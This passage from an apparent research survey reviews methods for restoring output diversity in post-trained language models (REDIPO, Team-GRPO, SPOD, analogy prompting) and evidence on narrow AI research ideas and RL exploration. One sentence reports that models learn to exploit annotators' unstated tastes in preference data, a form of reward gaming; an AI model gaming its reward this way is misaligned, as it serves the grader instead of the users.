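The reward model's scores have no fixed range, and the team set $\varepsilon$ based on their spread. But if the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer an answer with a six-point lead more than 99% of the time, so some pairs may train the model to prefer a clearly worse answer. The marginal diversity score also depends only on the nearest neighbour, so an unusual idea that appears twice in the pool scores about as low as one that appears 20 times.

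The rewriting step also changes some ideas. One member of the team checked 30 rewritten answers per model and found that 28 of OLMo's, 26 of LLaMA's and 21 of Qwen's kept at least part of the original subject. Several of Qwen's original answers were empty or incoherent, so there was no idea to keep.

The table shows the results for three models. Distinct-10 comes from *NoveltyBench*, IFEval is the test of checkable instructions, and the attack success rate comes from direct harmful requests in the HarmBench test.

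| Model | Training | Distinct-10 | MT-Bench | IFEval | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 8.78 | 5.48 | 34.9% | 41.3% |
| | Instruct | 2.56 | 7.45 | 81.7% | 4.2% |
| | + DPO | 2.56 | 7.11 | 81.3% | 6.3% |
| | + DivPO | 2.57 | 7.28 | 83.2% | 5.0% |
| | + REDIPO | 6.00 | 7.04 | 81.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Base | 8.17 | 5.01 | 22.9% | 55.4% |
| | Instruct | 5.57 | 6.92 | 82.3% | 10.4% |
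| | + DPO | 5.17 | 6.70 | 81.9% | 9.2% |
| | + DivPO | 5.23 | 7.06 | 82.8% | 9.2% |
| | + REDIPO | 7.43 | 6.96 | 84.3% | 8.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Base | 8.79 | 4.38 | 8.9% | 52.5% |
| | Instruct | 5.16 | 6.48 | 74.3% | 22.5% |
| | + DPO | 3.67 | 6.46 | 64.5% | 36.7% |
| | + DivPO | 4.97 | 6.08 | 60.4% | 25.0% |
| | + REDIPO | 7.42 | 6.59 | 68.4% | 19.2% |

REDIPO closed 55–72% of the gap in distinct answers between the instruct and base models, gains much larger than the margins of error. System prompts that asked the instruct models for unusual answers increased variety far less, raising Qwen from 2.56 to 3.75 distinct answers and LLaMA from 5.16 to 5.21. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, REDIPO scored within 0.7 percentage points of each instruct model.

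The alignment scores are encouraging, but some fell. Qwen's MT-Bench score dropped from 7.45 to 7.04, though the 95% intervals of about ±0.3 overlap. LLaMA's IFEval score dropped from 74.3% to 68.4%. Those intervals also overlap, but if the two scores are independent, the 5.9-point drop is slightly larger than chance would usually explain. LLaMA's score dropped even more under DPO and DivPO, so part of the drop may come from further DPO training on this data rather than from rewarding variety.

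The attack success rate fell for all three models, but each fall is well within the margin of error. The results are good evidence that REDIPO did not make these models much less safe against direct requests, but weak evidence that it made them safer. On LLaMA, it changed seven safe responses to unsafe ones, compared with 40 for DPO and 23 for DivPO, and changed more than seven unsafe responses to safe ones. All the figures come from single training runs, and the margins of error reflect only the choice of test prompts, so a second run could differ by more than those margins.

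Samuel and colleagues compared REDIPO with DDPO separately, on Qwen3-4B and 5,500 prompts from the Reddit story data.

| Measure | Instruct model | DDPO | REDIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-10 | 2.56 | 6.83 | 5.88 |
| MT-Bench | 7.45 | 5.29 | 7.38 |
| IFEval | 81.7% | 56.6% | 81.7% |
| Attack success rate | 4.2% | 29.6% | 7.5% |

DDPO gave more distinct answers but undid much of the model's earlier tuning. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss function, because DDPO trained on human-written Reddit stories and REDIPO trained on answers from the models themselves. Training on Reddit stories could easily shift an assistant away from its usual behaviour, however the loss weights the pairs. REDIPO's attack success rate was higher than the instruct model's this time, at 7.5% against 4.2%. This difference is also within the margin of error, but it is another reason not to read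 the earlier falls as a safety benefit.

To find out which steps mattered, the team removed them one at a time for OLMo.

| Version | Distinct-10 |
|---|---|
| Instruct model | 5.57 |
| Random choice of pairs | 5.76 |
| No rewriting of base-model answers | 6.64 |
| No limit on the reward gap | 7.18 |
| No quality filter | 7.21 |
| Full method | 7.43 |

Nearly all the gain disappeared when the team chose pairs at random, so adding new ideas to the pool is not enough unless the choice of pairs favours unusual ones. The filter and the limit on the reward gap are meant to protect quality, and alignment scores fell slightly without them. These drops are too small to be conclusive, since the paper gives two different MT-Bench scores for the full method (6.96 and 7.05). A stricter limit of $\varepsilon=1$ still produced 6.93 distinct answers with an MT-Bench score of 7.13, so it may be the better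 setting for developers who worry about quality.

The gains in diversity look more mixed in individual answers than in the scores. When asked for one style of combat sport, LLaMA named boxing ten times out of ten after DPO. With REDIPO it named five sports, though boxing still came up four times. When Qwen was asked to invent a monster for a game about a child lost underground, the instruct model kept producing the ghost of a lost child, while REDIPO's ten monsters included a glass watcher, a stone spider and an obsidian guard. However, seven of the ten names still contained "Glimmer" or "Gloom", which the instruct model had also favoured.

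Distinct-k also counts poor answers, so a better test would measure how many of the additional answers were worth having. The experiments covered models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the team trained only a small set of added weights in each. It is still unknown whether the method works as well in a much larger model.

### Rewarding a whole set of answers

An answer is unusual only in relation to others, so it seems natural to reward the set of answers that the model has just produced. DARLING (2025) multiplies each answer's quality score by how much the answer differs from the others to the same prompt. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses determinantal point processes, which score a set by the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two answers with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, which is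 0 when they are identical and 1 when they are unrelated.

GRPO, the standard algorithm for training with such rewards, samples $K$ answers to a prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result, called the advantage, determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely. When each reward depends only on its own answer, subtracting the average reduces noise without changing the direction of training.

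Gao, Shi and colleagues proved in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) that this no longer holds when the reward depends on the rest of the group. An unusual answer makes the other answers more distinctive too, which raises their rewards and therefore the group's average. GRPO subtracts that average from each answer's reward, so it penalises the unusual answer for raising the others' rewards.

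In a simple example with two answers, each answer's reward is $q(1+2d)$, where $q$ is its quality and $d$ is the distance between the two.

| Qualities | Distance | Rewards | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 (same answer twice) | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 1 (different answers) | 2.4 and 2.4 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 and 0.7 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 1 | 2.7 and 2.1 | +0.3 and −0.3 |

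The first two rows have the same advantages, so GRPO rewards two good ideas no more than one good idea repeated. In the last row, the variety bonus makes things worse. Because the two answers differ, it triples the push towards the better one and away from the other.

More generally, if $\mathrm{own}(y)$ is the reward an answer can expect for itself and $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ the total reward that the rest of the group can expect alongside it, training favours answers with a high value of

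$$\mathrm{own}(y)+\alpha\,\mathrm{ext}(y)$$

To improve the reward of the whole group, $\alpha$ should be 1, but GRPO sets it to $-1/(K-1)$. When the reward adds a simple bonus to quality based on the distance between pairs, GRPO keeps only $(K-2)/(2(K-1))$ of the bonus's intended weight. This fraction is zero for two samples, a third for four and 43% for eight, and it never reaches half. Multiplying the bonus by 3 for groups of four, or by 7/3 for groups of eight, corrects this. No multiplier gives an exact correction when the reward multiplies quality by distance, as DARLING's does, although the remaining loss can be small in larger groups.

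The remedy, Team-GRPO, gives each answer credit for what it adds to the group. If $\bar r(\mathcal G)$ is the average reward of the group and $\bar r(\mathcal G\setminus y_k)$ is the average after removing answer $k$ and recalculating the rewards, the advantage is

$$A_k=K\big[\bar r(\mathcal G)-\bar r(\mathcal G\setminus y_k)\big]$$

With only two samples, removing one leaves nothing to compare, so the method uses the pair's total reward and subtracts an estimate that does not depend on the answer in question. When the reward uses distances between pairs of answers, the calculation needs no extra model calls.

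Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 4,000 real user requests with a DARLING-style reward, then tested it on 400 *NoveltyBench* prompts. The table gives averages over three runs. Utility is the benchmark's combined measure of variety and quality. The last column is the average quality of the first answer, scored out of 10.

| Training | Distinct-10 | Utility | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|
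| Before this training | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, two samples | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, two samples | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, eight samples | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, eight samples | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

Ordinary GRPO reduced variety even with a reward designed to encourage it. Team-GRPO slightly increased the number of distinct answers. It also improved the first answer, but by less than GRPO did. Team-GRPO kept its advantage in variety and utility when compared with a GRPO model that had moved equally far from the starting model, and when Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced the benchmark's own scoring models. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes.

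This is some of the best evidence that training can improve answers without narrowing them. However, it covers only quality as scored by a reward model, not refusals or checkable instructions. Team-GRPO also preserved the variety of an already narrow model but did not restore what earlier training may have removed. The 4.5 distinct answers are well below the 8 or 9 from the base models in the REDIPO study, although the models and prompts differ.

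The same correction helped the model reproduce a range of opinions. The model answered survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and its answers were scored by their squared error against the real distribution of answers. The error was 0.20 before training. With two samples per question, GRPO raised it to 0.49 because the model gave the majority answer almost every time, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. With eight samples, GRPO's error was 0.18, still more than twice Team-GRPO's.

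Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, report a less favourable test of set rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING and with DGRPO, which adapts DDPO's idea to GRPO, and drew 64 answers to each *NoveltyBench* prompt. Their alternative keeps the answering model frozen and trains a second model to write a short hint before each answer, such as a suggestion to build a scene around an object that should not exist in that era. The last column counts distinct, high-quality answers that differ from the starting model's.

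| Method | Quality, out of 100 | Distinct answers out of 64 | Distinct, good and unlike the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.5 | 18.1 | none by definition |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| DGRPO | 87.5 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| Hints from a second model | 88.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |

DARLING mostly improved quality, while DGRPO mostly improved variety. Adding an explicit reward for answers that differ from the original model's raised the last column to 16.4 for DARLING, 7.6 for DGRPO and 22.8 for the hints. Quality fell in all three cases, most sharply for DGRPO.

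Larger groups did not solve the problem. When Albalak and colleagues increased DGRPO's groups from 8 answers to 64, quality fell from 77 to 69 and the number of distinct answers fell from 33 to 25. The bias that Gao and colleagues describe usually shrinks in larger groups for rewards of this kind, so it is unlikely to be the only cause. Albalak and colleagues argue that rewarding any particular creative answer makes that answer more common, and so less creative. Hints avoid this because training never targets the answers. Lehman and Stanley, who developed novelty search, co-wrote the paper. The method is closer to running a search outside the model than to making the assistant more varied.

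### Does only surface variety return?

Ten stories can differ in every measured respect and still feel the same. They might have different characters, settings and vocabulary, but all open with the weather and move from loss to quiet acceptance. *NoveltyBench* could count them as ten distinct answers, and their embeddings would probably be far apart.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026), an ICML workshop paper, finds that variety in stories' emotional arcs and types of opening still collapses under training methods meant to preserve it. Its preliminary explanation is that preference data contain unstated tastes, which the model learns to exploit and training then amplifies. For example, if annotators slightly prefer hopeful endings, a bonus for unusual words won't stop every story from ending hopefully. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) criticizes earlier research for measuring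 repeated tokens and embedding distances without saying which properties of a story are worth preserving.

The objection is strongest against the curiosity bonus, which rewards individual tokens, and against DivPO's story experiments, which counted distinct words. It also applies to DDPO, because the raters compared summaries, where a change of setting is obvious but a repeated opening is lost. For REDIPO, its strength depends on the request. When someone asks for a combat sport, five different sports are five different answers, and emotional arcs are irrelevant. REDIPO's monsters varied in concept, but their names kept the old pattern, so a method can restore the deeper kind of variety and still miss some on the surface.

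REDIPO can favor a tragic ending over a hopeful one only if some candidate stories are tragic, stay tragic when the instruct model rewrites them, and pass the quality filter. The team prompted the model to keep the tone, but checked only whether the rewrites kept the subject. A reward model that scores hopeful endings higher could also remove many of the tragic stories before pairing.

DivPO accepts any measure of variety, so developers could include emotional arc. But someone has to think of the feature first, as with the archives of quality-diversity search. Readers often notice a repeated pattern only after seeing many stories, as they did with Elias and his lighthouse, and by then the model has already learned it.

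## Variety in AI-generated research ideas

People noticed that Elias and his lighthouse kept appearing only after reading many stories. Someone who asks an assistant for a research idea may read only a few, and each can look original. As researchers hand more of this work to models, a narrow range of ideas could leave whole directions untried. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of systems that automate research, cites an argument that diversity collapse from preference tuning is one reason today's agents are poorly suited to making discoveries on their own.

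In research, one excellent idea can make up for many failures, so the number of different ideas matters. Suppose each distinct idea has an independent 1% chance of working. Testing 20 ideas gives a team an 18% chance of at least one success, and testing 200 raises it to 87%. If the 200 are only rewordings of the same 20 ideas, the chance stays at 18%.

### Ratings of single ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing researchers for one idea each and had an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose ideas on the same topics. Expert reviewers, who did not know the source of each idea, rated the agent's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84. Ratings of feasibility and overall quality were similar.

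The agent first generated 4,000 ideas on each topic. The prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and included an instruction not to repeat them. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to any earlier one exceeded 0.8, which left only about 200 ideas per topic. New ideas became rarer as the pool grew, until the number of distinct ideas levelled off. Nobody collected 4,000 human ideas on the same topics, so it is unclear how much of this repetition people would have avoided. A fixed similarity threshold can also count different ideas as duplicates because they share subject matter.

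High novelty ratings and a 95% duplicate rate are compatible because the reviewers rated ideas one at a time. If $s(y_i)$ is the rating of idea $i$, the average for a pool of $N$ ideas is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(y_i)$$

Each term depends on a single idea, so replacing the whole pool with copies of one idea that had the average rating would not change the result. Here the reviewers could not notice the repetition, because the team removed the duplicates before choosing which ideas to show them.

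The ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas would work. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 human ones, assigned at random within each person's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each, and other experts then reviewed the finished projects blind.

| Average score out of 10 | Model's ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after |
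|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

The model's ideas dropped significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores. Human ideas had higher final scores, but with only 43 projects those gaps could be due to chance. The study didn't measure variety, and its model dates from 2024. It still strengthens the case for variety, because if experts can't tell in advance which ideas will work, a research group needs several different ones to test.

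### How models' ideas differ from published ones

Researchers have to compare sets of ideas to tell whether one is narrow. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) extracted the central idea from each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, and identified four to eight earlier papers that it built on. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and had each model propose an idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then sorted all the ideas into seven categories by the gap they addressed and seven by the kind of method they used.

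| | Published ideas | Models' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is a missing link between existing lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| The method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Effective number of kinds of gap, out of 7 | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Effective number of kinds of method, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

The last two rows convert the study's entropies into effective numbers. In a closer analysis of two of the models, "integrate" was the main operation in 34% of their ideas, compared with 2% of published ones. Researchers replaced one component of an existing method more often than the models did (9% against 1%). Given the same earlier papers, the two models' ideas were also more similar to each other than to the published idea.

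Rating ideas one at a time can miss a lack of variety across them. On the study's automatic scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals were slightly more specific than the published ideas and contained less boilerplate, but they covered a narrower range of research gaps.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because each one is compared with thousands of authors. Those authors had also run experiments, talked to colleagues and abandoned ideas that failed, while the models had only a handful of abstracts and an instruction to find gaps across them. That instruction makes proposals to combine things likely. However, Chen and colleagues report that the models showed the same preference under other wordings, and that when two models were given summaries of the full papers, their proposals moved slightly further from the published ideas. Nobody carried out the models' proposals, so the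 study can't show whether favoring combinations leads to worse research.

### Causes in training and in use

All of these models had been through post-training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap post-training caused. The way a model is run can also narrow its ideas. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering, the share of its ideas that linked existing work rose from 50% to 71%, even though its weights were the same.

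In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written proposal into code, runs the experiment and returns the result. They used this result as the reward in reinforcement learning, training Qwen3-30B to propose better ways of training language models. The average reward rose, but the best idea did not improve, because the model converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. Although the study used a verifiable reward rather than preference tuning, it is the most direct evidence here that narrowing can hold back discovery, since a researcher would care about the best idea rather than the average.

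In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of variety in models that learn to suggest software improvements from the history of code repositories. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, measures of wording changed by 2–8%, while measures of the range of methods worsened by 18–29%. The model described the same few kinds of change in different words. A more accurate reward model made this worse. As its accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals rose from 55% to 83%, the most common kind of change grew from 49% to 63% of the output.

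Discussion between agents can make their ideas less varied, even without any training. Developers often give agents different roles, hoping for more varied proposals. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, mainly with DeepSeek-V3, running 50 discussions on each of 20 topics for every type of group. Leaderless groups of agents playing early-career researchers had a Vendi score of 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups playing experts from different fields. However, a model judge rated the experts' proposals higher for quality (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10).

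The team attributes the difference to the combination of expertise and hierarchy rather than expertise alone, because senior personas produced more variety than junior ones when the agents talked as equals. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven raised the Vendi score only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Discussions started out most varied when each agent wrote down its ideas before seeing anyone else's, a technique that human groups also use.

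Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure of the interaction, not the model, is the main cause of collapse. Their results with GPT-5.1 complicate this conclusion, because its proposals stayed in much the same narrow region however the group was set up. Chen and colleagues attribute this to heavy alignment, but the evidence is weak because they compared models from different companies, which differ in many ways besides alignment.

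### Different papers and distant analogies

The papers a model reads before proposing ideas can narrow or widen the range of those ideas. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used ten open models to generate 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics. They tested five ways of choosing eight papers to give the model, and compared each with a prompt that gave only the topic.

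In the main comparison, which used four models from 2025, ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6–17.9% less varied than ideas written without any papers. When the team pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five methods of selecting papers produced 10.2–18.1% more variety than ideas based on the topic alone. The fifth method, which followed chains of citations and tended to return similar sets, gave no benefit. Average ratings of quality and novelty differed much less between the methods, so most of the effect would not have shown up in those ratings.

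To measure each paper's influence, Wang and colleagues removed the papers one at a time and recorded how much the model's predictions for the finished text changed. In 79% of ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on every part of the proposal. Even when the team shuffled the papers, the one listed first had 22–35% of the influence, compared with 12.5% if all eight had equal influence. Changing the papers and their order between requests is therefore a simple way to get different ideas.

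The benefit may be temporary. In the 2026 versions of the same models, the advantage in variety disappeared on average, mainly because ideas written without papers had become more varied. The quality scores of those ideas had also fallen by about a third of a point out of 10, so newer models haven't fully solved the problem.

Another remedy is to have the model look for solutions in a distant field. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) first ask a model to describe the objects in a research problem and how they relate, and then to find a problem in another field with the same relations. For example, an implant that releases a cancer drug into tissue resembles an underground tank that leaks chemicals into soil. In a second request, they ask the model to find a solution in the other field, here a method for predicting how pollution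 spreads through groundwater.

The researchers collected 150 solutions per problem from three commercial models. Solutions from ordinary requests had a Vendi score, a measure of diversity, of 5.8. Asking the models to look in other fields raised the score to 8.3, and using analogies raised it to about 16. A model judge rated 50–69% of the analogy-based solutions as novel, depending on the model that wrote them, compared with 2–9% for ordinary requests. The models' weights never changed, so post-training had not removed their ability to produce these solutions.

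Some of the added variety was probably impractical, since people judged the analogy-based solutions to be a reasonable approach 67% of the time. Shen and colleagues also implemented solutions for four biomedical problems and report gains over established methods, including the best results so far on two datasets about short strands of genetic material. These four successes show that distant analogies can produce useful solutions, but not how often they do.

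### Training against a favourite method

Zou and colleagues try to correct the training itself. The set-level rewards described earlier pay for differences between answers, while their method, SPOD, reduces the advantage of whichever kind of idea usually scores well:

1. Label each proposal with its method family, such as a change to the optimiser or to the attention mechanism.
2. Measure how far each family's average reward lies above or below the average across families, in standard deviations. Call this $\varphi(c)$.
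3. Replace the reward $R_i$ with $R_i-\beta\,s(G)\,\varphi(c_i)$, where $s(G)$ is the spread of rewards among the proposals for the current task and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction.
4. Leave the best proposal in each family uncorrected.

Suppose two attention ideas have rewards of 0.80 and 0.70 and an optimiser idea has 0.66, so the spread is about 0.06. If attention has a $\varphi$ of 1.2 and $\beta$ is 1, SPOD lowers the weaker attention idea's reward to 0.63, below the optimiser idea's, and leaves the stronger one's at 0.80. SPOD therefore protects the best idea in each family and discourages near-repeats, much as MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate in each cell.

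The team tested a 0.5-billion-parameter model on records from a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. The model made eight proposals for each task. On one random seed, at least one of the eight was a hit in 91.3% of tasks with SPOD and 69.6% with GRPO. Averaged over five seeds, the figures were 87.0% with SPOD and 72.2% with GRPO.

These hit rates are less impressive than they look because a hit means only that a proposal belonged to the right family out of five, not that it would have worked, and only 23 tasks had a known answer. Eight random guesses would include the right family 83% of the time. GRPO did worse than that, which is good evidence of collapse, and SPOD did only slightly better. Spreading guesses across families doesn't help with the top-ranked proposal, which was in the right family 40% of the time for SPOD and 30% for GRPO, with large differences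 between seeds.

A test on an online store's recommendation system is more informative, because a coding agent implemented the proposals of an 8-billion-parameter model. At least one of the top three proposals improved the system's training loss in 83% of cases with SPOD and 79% without it. The first proposal alone did so in 69% and 68% of cases, respectively. Variety should help more over several attempts than on the first, and the results fit that pattern, but the gain was small.

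### Search with an automatic test

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, searches over programs without changing the language models it uses. It keeps a population of candidate programs, uses language models to write modified versions, and scores each one automatically. Si and colleagues mention its new algorithms for multiplying matrices and its constructions for open mathematical problems. Ding and colleagues count it among the clearest successes of automated research and credit its automatic tests for that success. These results show that tuned models can contribute to discoveries inside a search, but they don't show how much the varied population helped.

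Si and colleagues also tried a search inspired by AlphaEvolve, using the same system for running experiments as in training. In each round, the model wrote 50 or 80 proposals. At first, half were variants of ideas that had beaten the starting recipe, and half had to be completely different from a sample of earlier ideas. The share that had to be different shrank over time. The table shows the best results within ten rounds.

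| Task | Starting recipe | Search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach a small model mathematics (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Train a small language model to a set standard (time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results come from a Stanford course and a public contest. On the second task, search with GPT-5 also clearly beat taking the best of the same number of independent proposals, so the feedback from earlier rounds helped.

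The evidence on variety is less clear. In the mathematics task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found early on that a simpler training algorithm worked better, and it kept refining that discovery. Its best result came in the second round. Sonnet and GPT-5 tended to level off early, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on. Search improved the best idea and reinforcement learning did not, but reinforcement learning was run on a different, smaller model, so these results don't directly compare the two methods.

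A search can also lose variety on its own. *PACEvolve* (2026) reports that in evolutionary search with language models, the agent often settles into small refinements and stops exploring. It proposes forcing the search to backtrack when it gets stuck. Keeping a population outside the model does not guarantee variety if every new candidate is a slight revision of the current best one.

### Discoveries made in 2026

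Models have made discoveries that experts had missed. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

This refutes any claim that narrowing keeps models from important new results, but it is much weaker evidence of how varied their ideas are. A discovery needs only one success, and mathematicians can check a proof however many attempts failed before it. A model with a narrow range might succeed because that range happened to include the right approach, or because its reasoning was strong enough to make a familiar approach work. The result also can't show whether a more varied model would have found the answer sooner or solved problems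 that this one could not.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reached a less favorable view in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work.

A model that both proposes research ideas and chooses which to pursue may discard the best one, even if the ideas are varied. AlphaEvolve largely avoids this problem because it uses a test to choose among ideas, but many research questions have no such test.

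## Exploration in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

When a task has an automatic test, developers can also use that test as the reward in reinforcement learning. But training can reinforce a correct solution only after the model produces it, so a model with little output diversity may never learn better strategies that it doesn't try.

Suppose only one strategy solves a certain kind of problem, the model uses it with probability 0.001, and it makes 16 attempts at each problem. The chance that at least one attempt uses the strategy is

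$$1-(1-0.001)^{16}\approx 1.6\%$$

In the other 98.4% of groups, every attempt fails. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so all 16 advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from these groups. When the strategy appears once, that attempt's advantage is 15/16 and each failed attempt's is −1/16. If earlier fine-tuning had cut the strategy's probability to 0.0001, only about one group in 600 would contain it.

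Reinforcement learning usually needs more than one success to teach a model a new behaviour. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but after repeated failures the player should try a hammer. Before training began, they calculated how many groups of attempts should contain a winning switch to the hammer. When the expected number was about 10, one run in ten learned to switch. Half did at 35, and nine in ten at 80. If 1.6% of groups contain a winning switch, reaching 35 would take about 2,200 groups; at about 0.16%, it would take about 22,000. The threshold changed with the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model, so 35 does not apply to every setup.

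In runs with too few successes using the rare switch, its probability fell by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and training kept reinforcing it. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. A strategy that seems unlearnable may therefore only need more training.

### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained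 version when each had 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt but reduce the number of problems it solves given many attempts. In an invented example, a base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and a harder one on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 80% of attempts and never solves the second. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 16% to 40%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both and the trained model solves only the first.

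Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so the team read each model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In the team's own training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

Several obvious remedies helped little. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly. A small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that a heavier penalty reduced the variety of summaries. Raising the trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy recovered only part of the loss. A model trained instead on worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed well above its base model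 throughout. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely but doesn't add new ones.

### Training that reaches new problems

Pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could not solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell.

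They attribute this to training on problems the model can already solve. If a model succeeds on one attempt in eight, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is practically 100%, so further practice can't raise it and can only make the model's solutions more alike. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average single-attempt accuracy on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

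Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. This works because the algorithm, unlike GRPO, gives every failed attempt a negative reward even if the whole group fails. Training then shifts probability from the sampled wrong answers to other answers. A model can therefore learn from groups without a success, though only what to avoid.

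Bayesian Boundary Gating weights each problem by how much training on it could still raise pass@k, and skips problems where the gain would be negligible. The table gives single-attempt accuracy, then pass@256. The ordinary training in the table already puts less weight on correct answers than most recipes do.

| Test | Base model | Ordinary training, 20 passes | Ordinary training, 5 passes | With gating |
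|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Gating kept most of the single-attempt gain and lost nothing at 256 attempts. It clearly beat the base model only on AIME, where the difference was three of 30 problems. Stopping early gave much of the same benefit.

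Better evidence for new abilities comes from a setting where researchers could check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch to shorten strings of symbols by applying fixed rules one at a time. They then used reinforcement learning on problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the model's output limit, rewarding only the right final symbol. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

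It did so by first becoming more reliable at the single rules and then merging several into one valid step. Most of its training problems came from the easiest level, where the starting model could solve half the problems within 64 attempts, so it had successes to learn from. The training set included no problems from the two hardest levels. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, showed a similar result when trained to simplify logic circuits.

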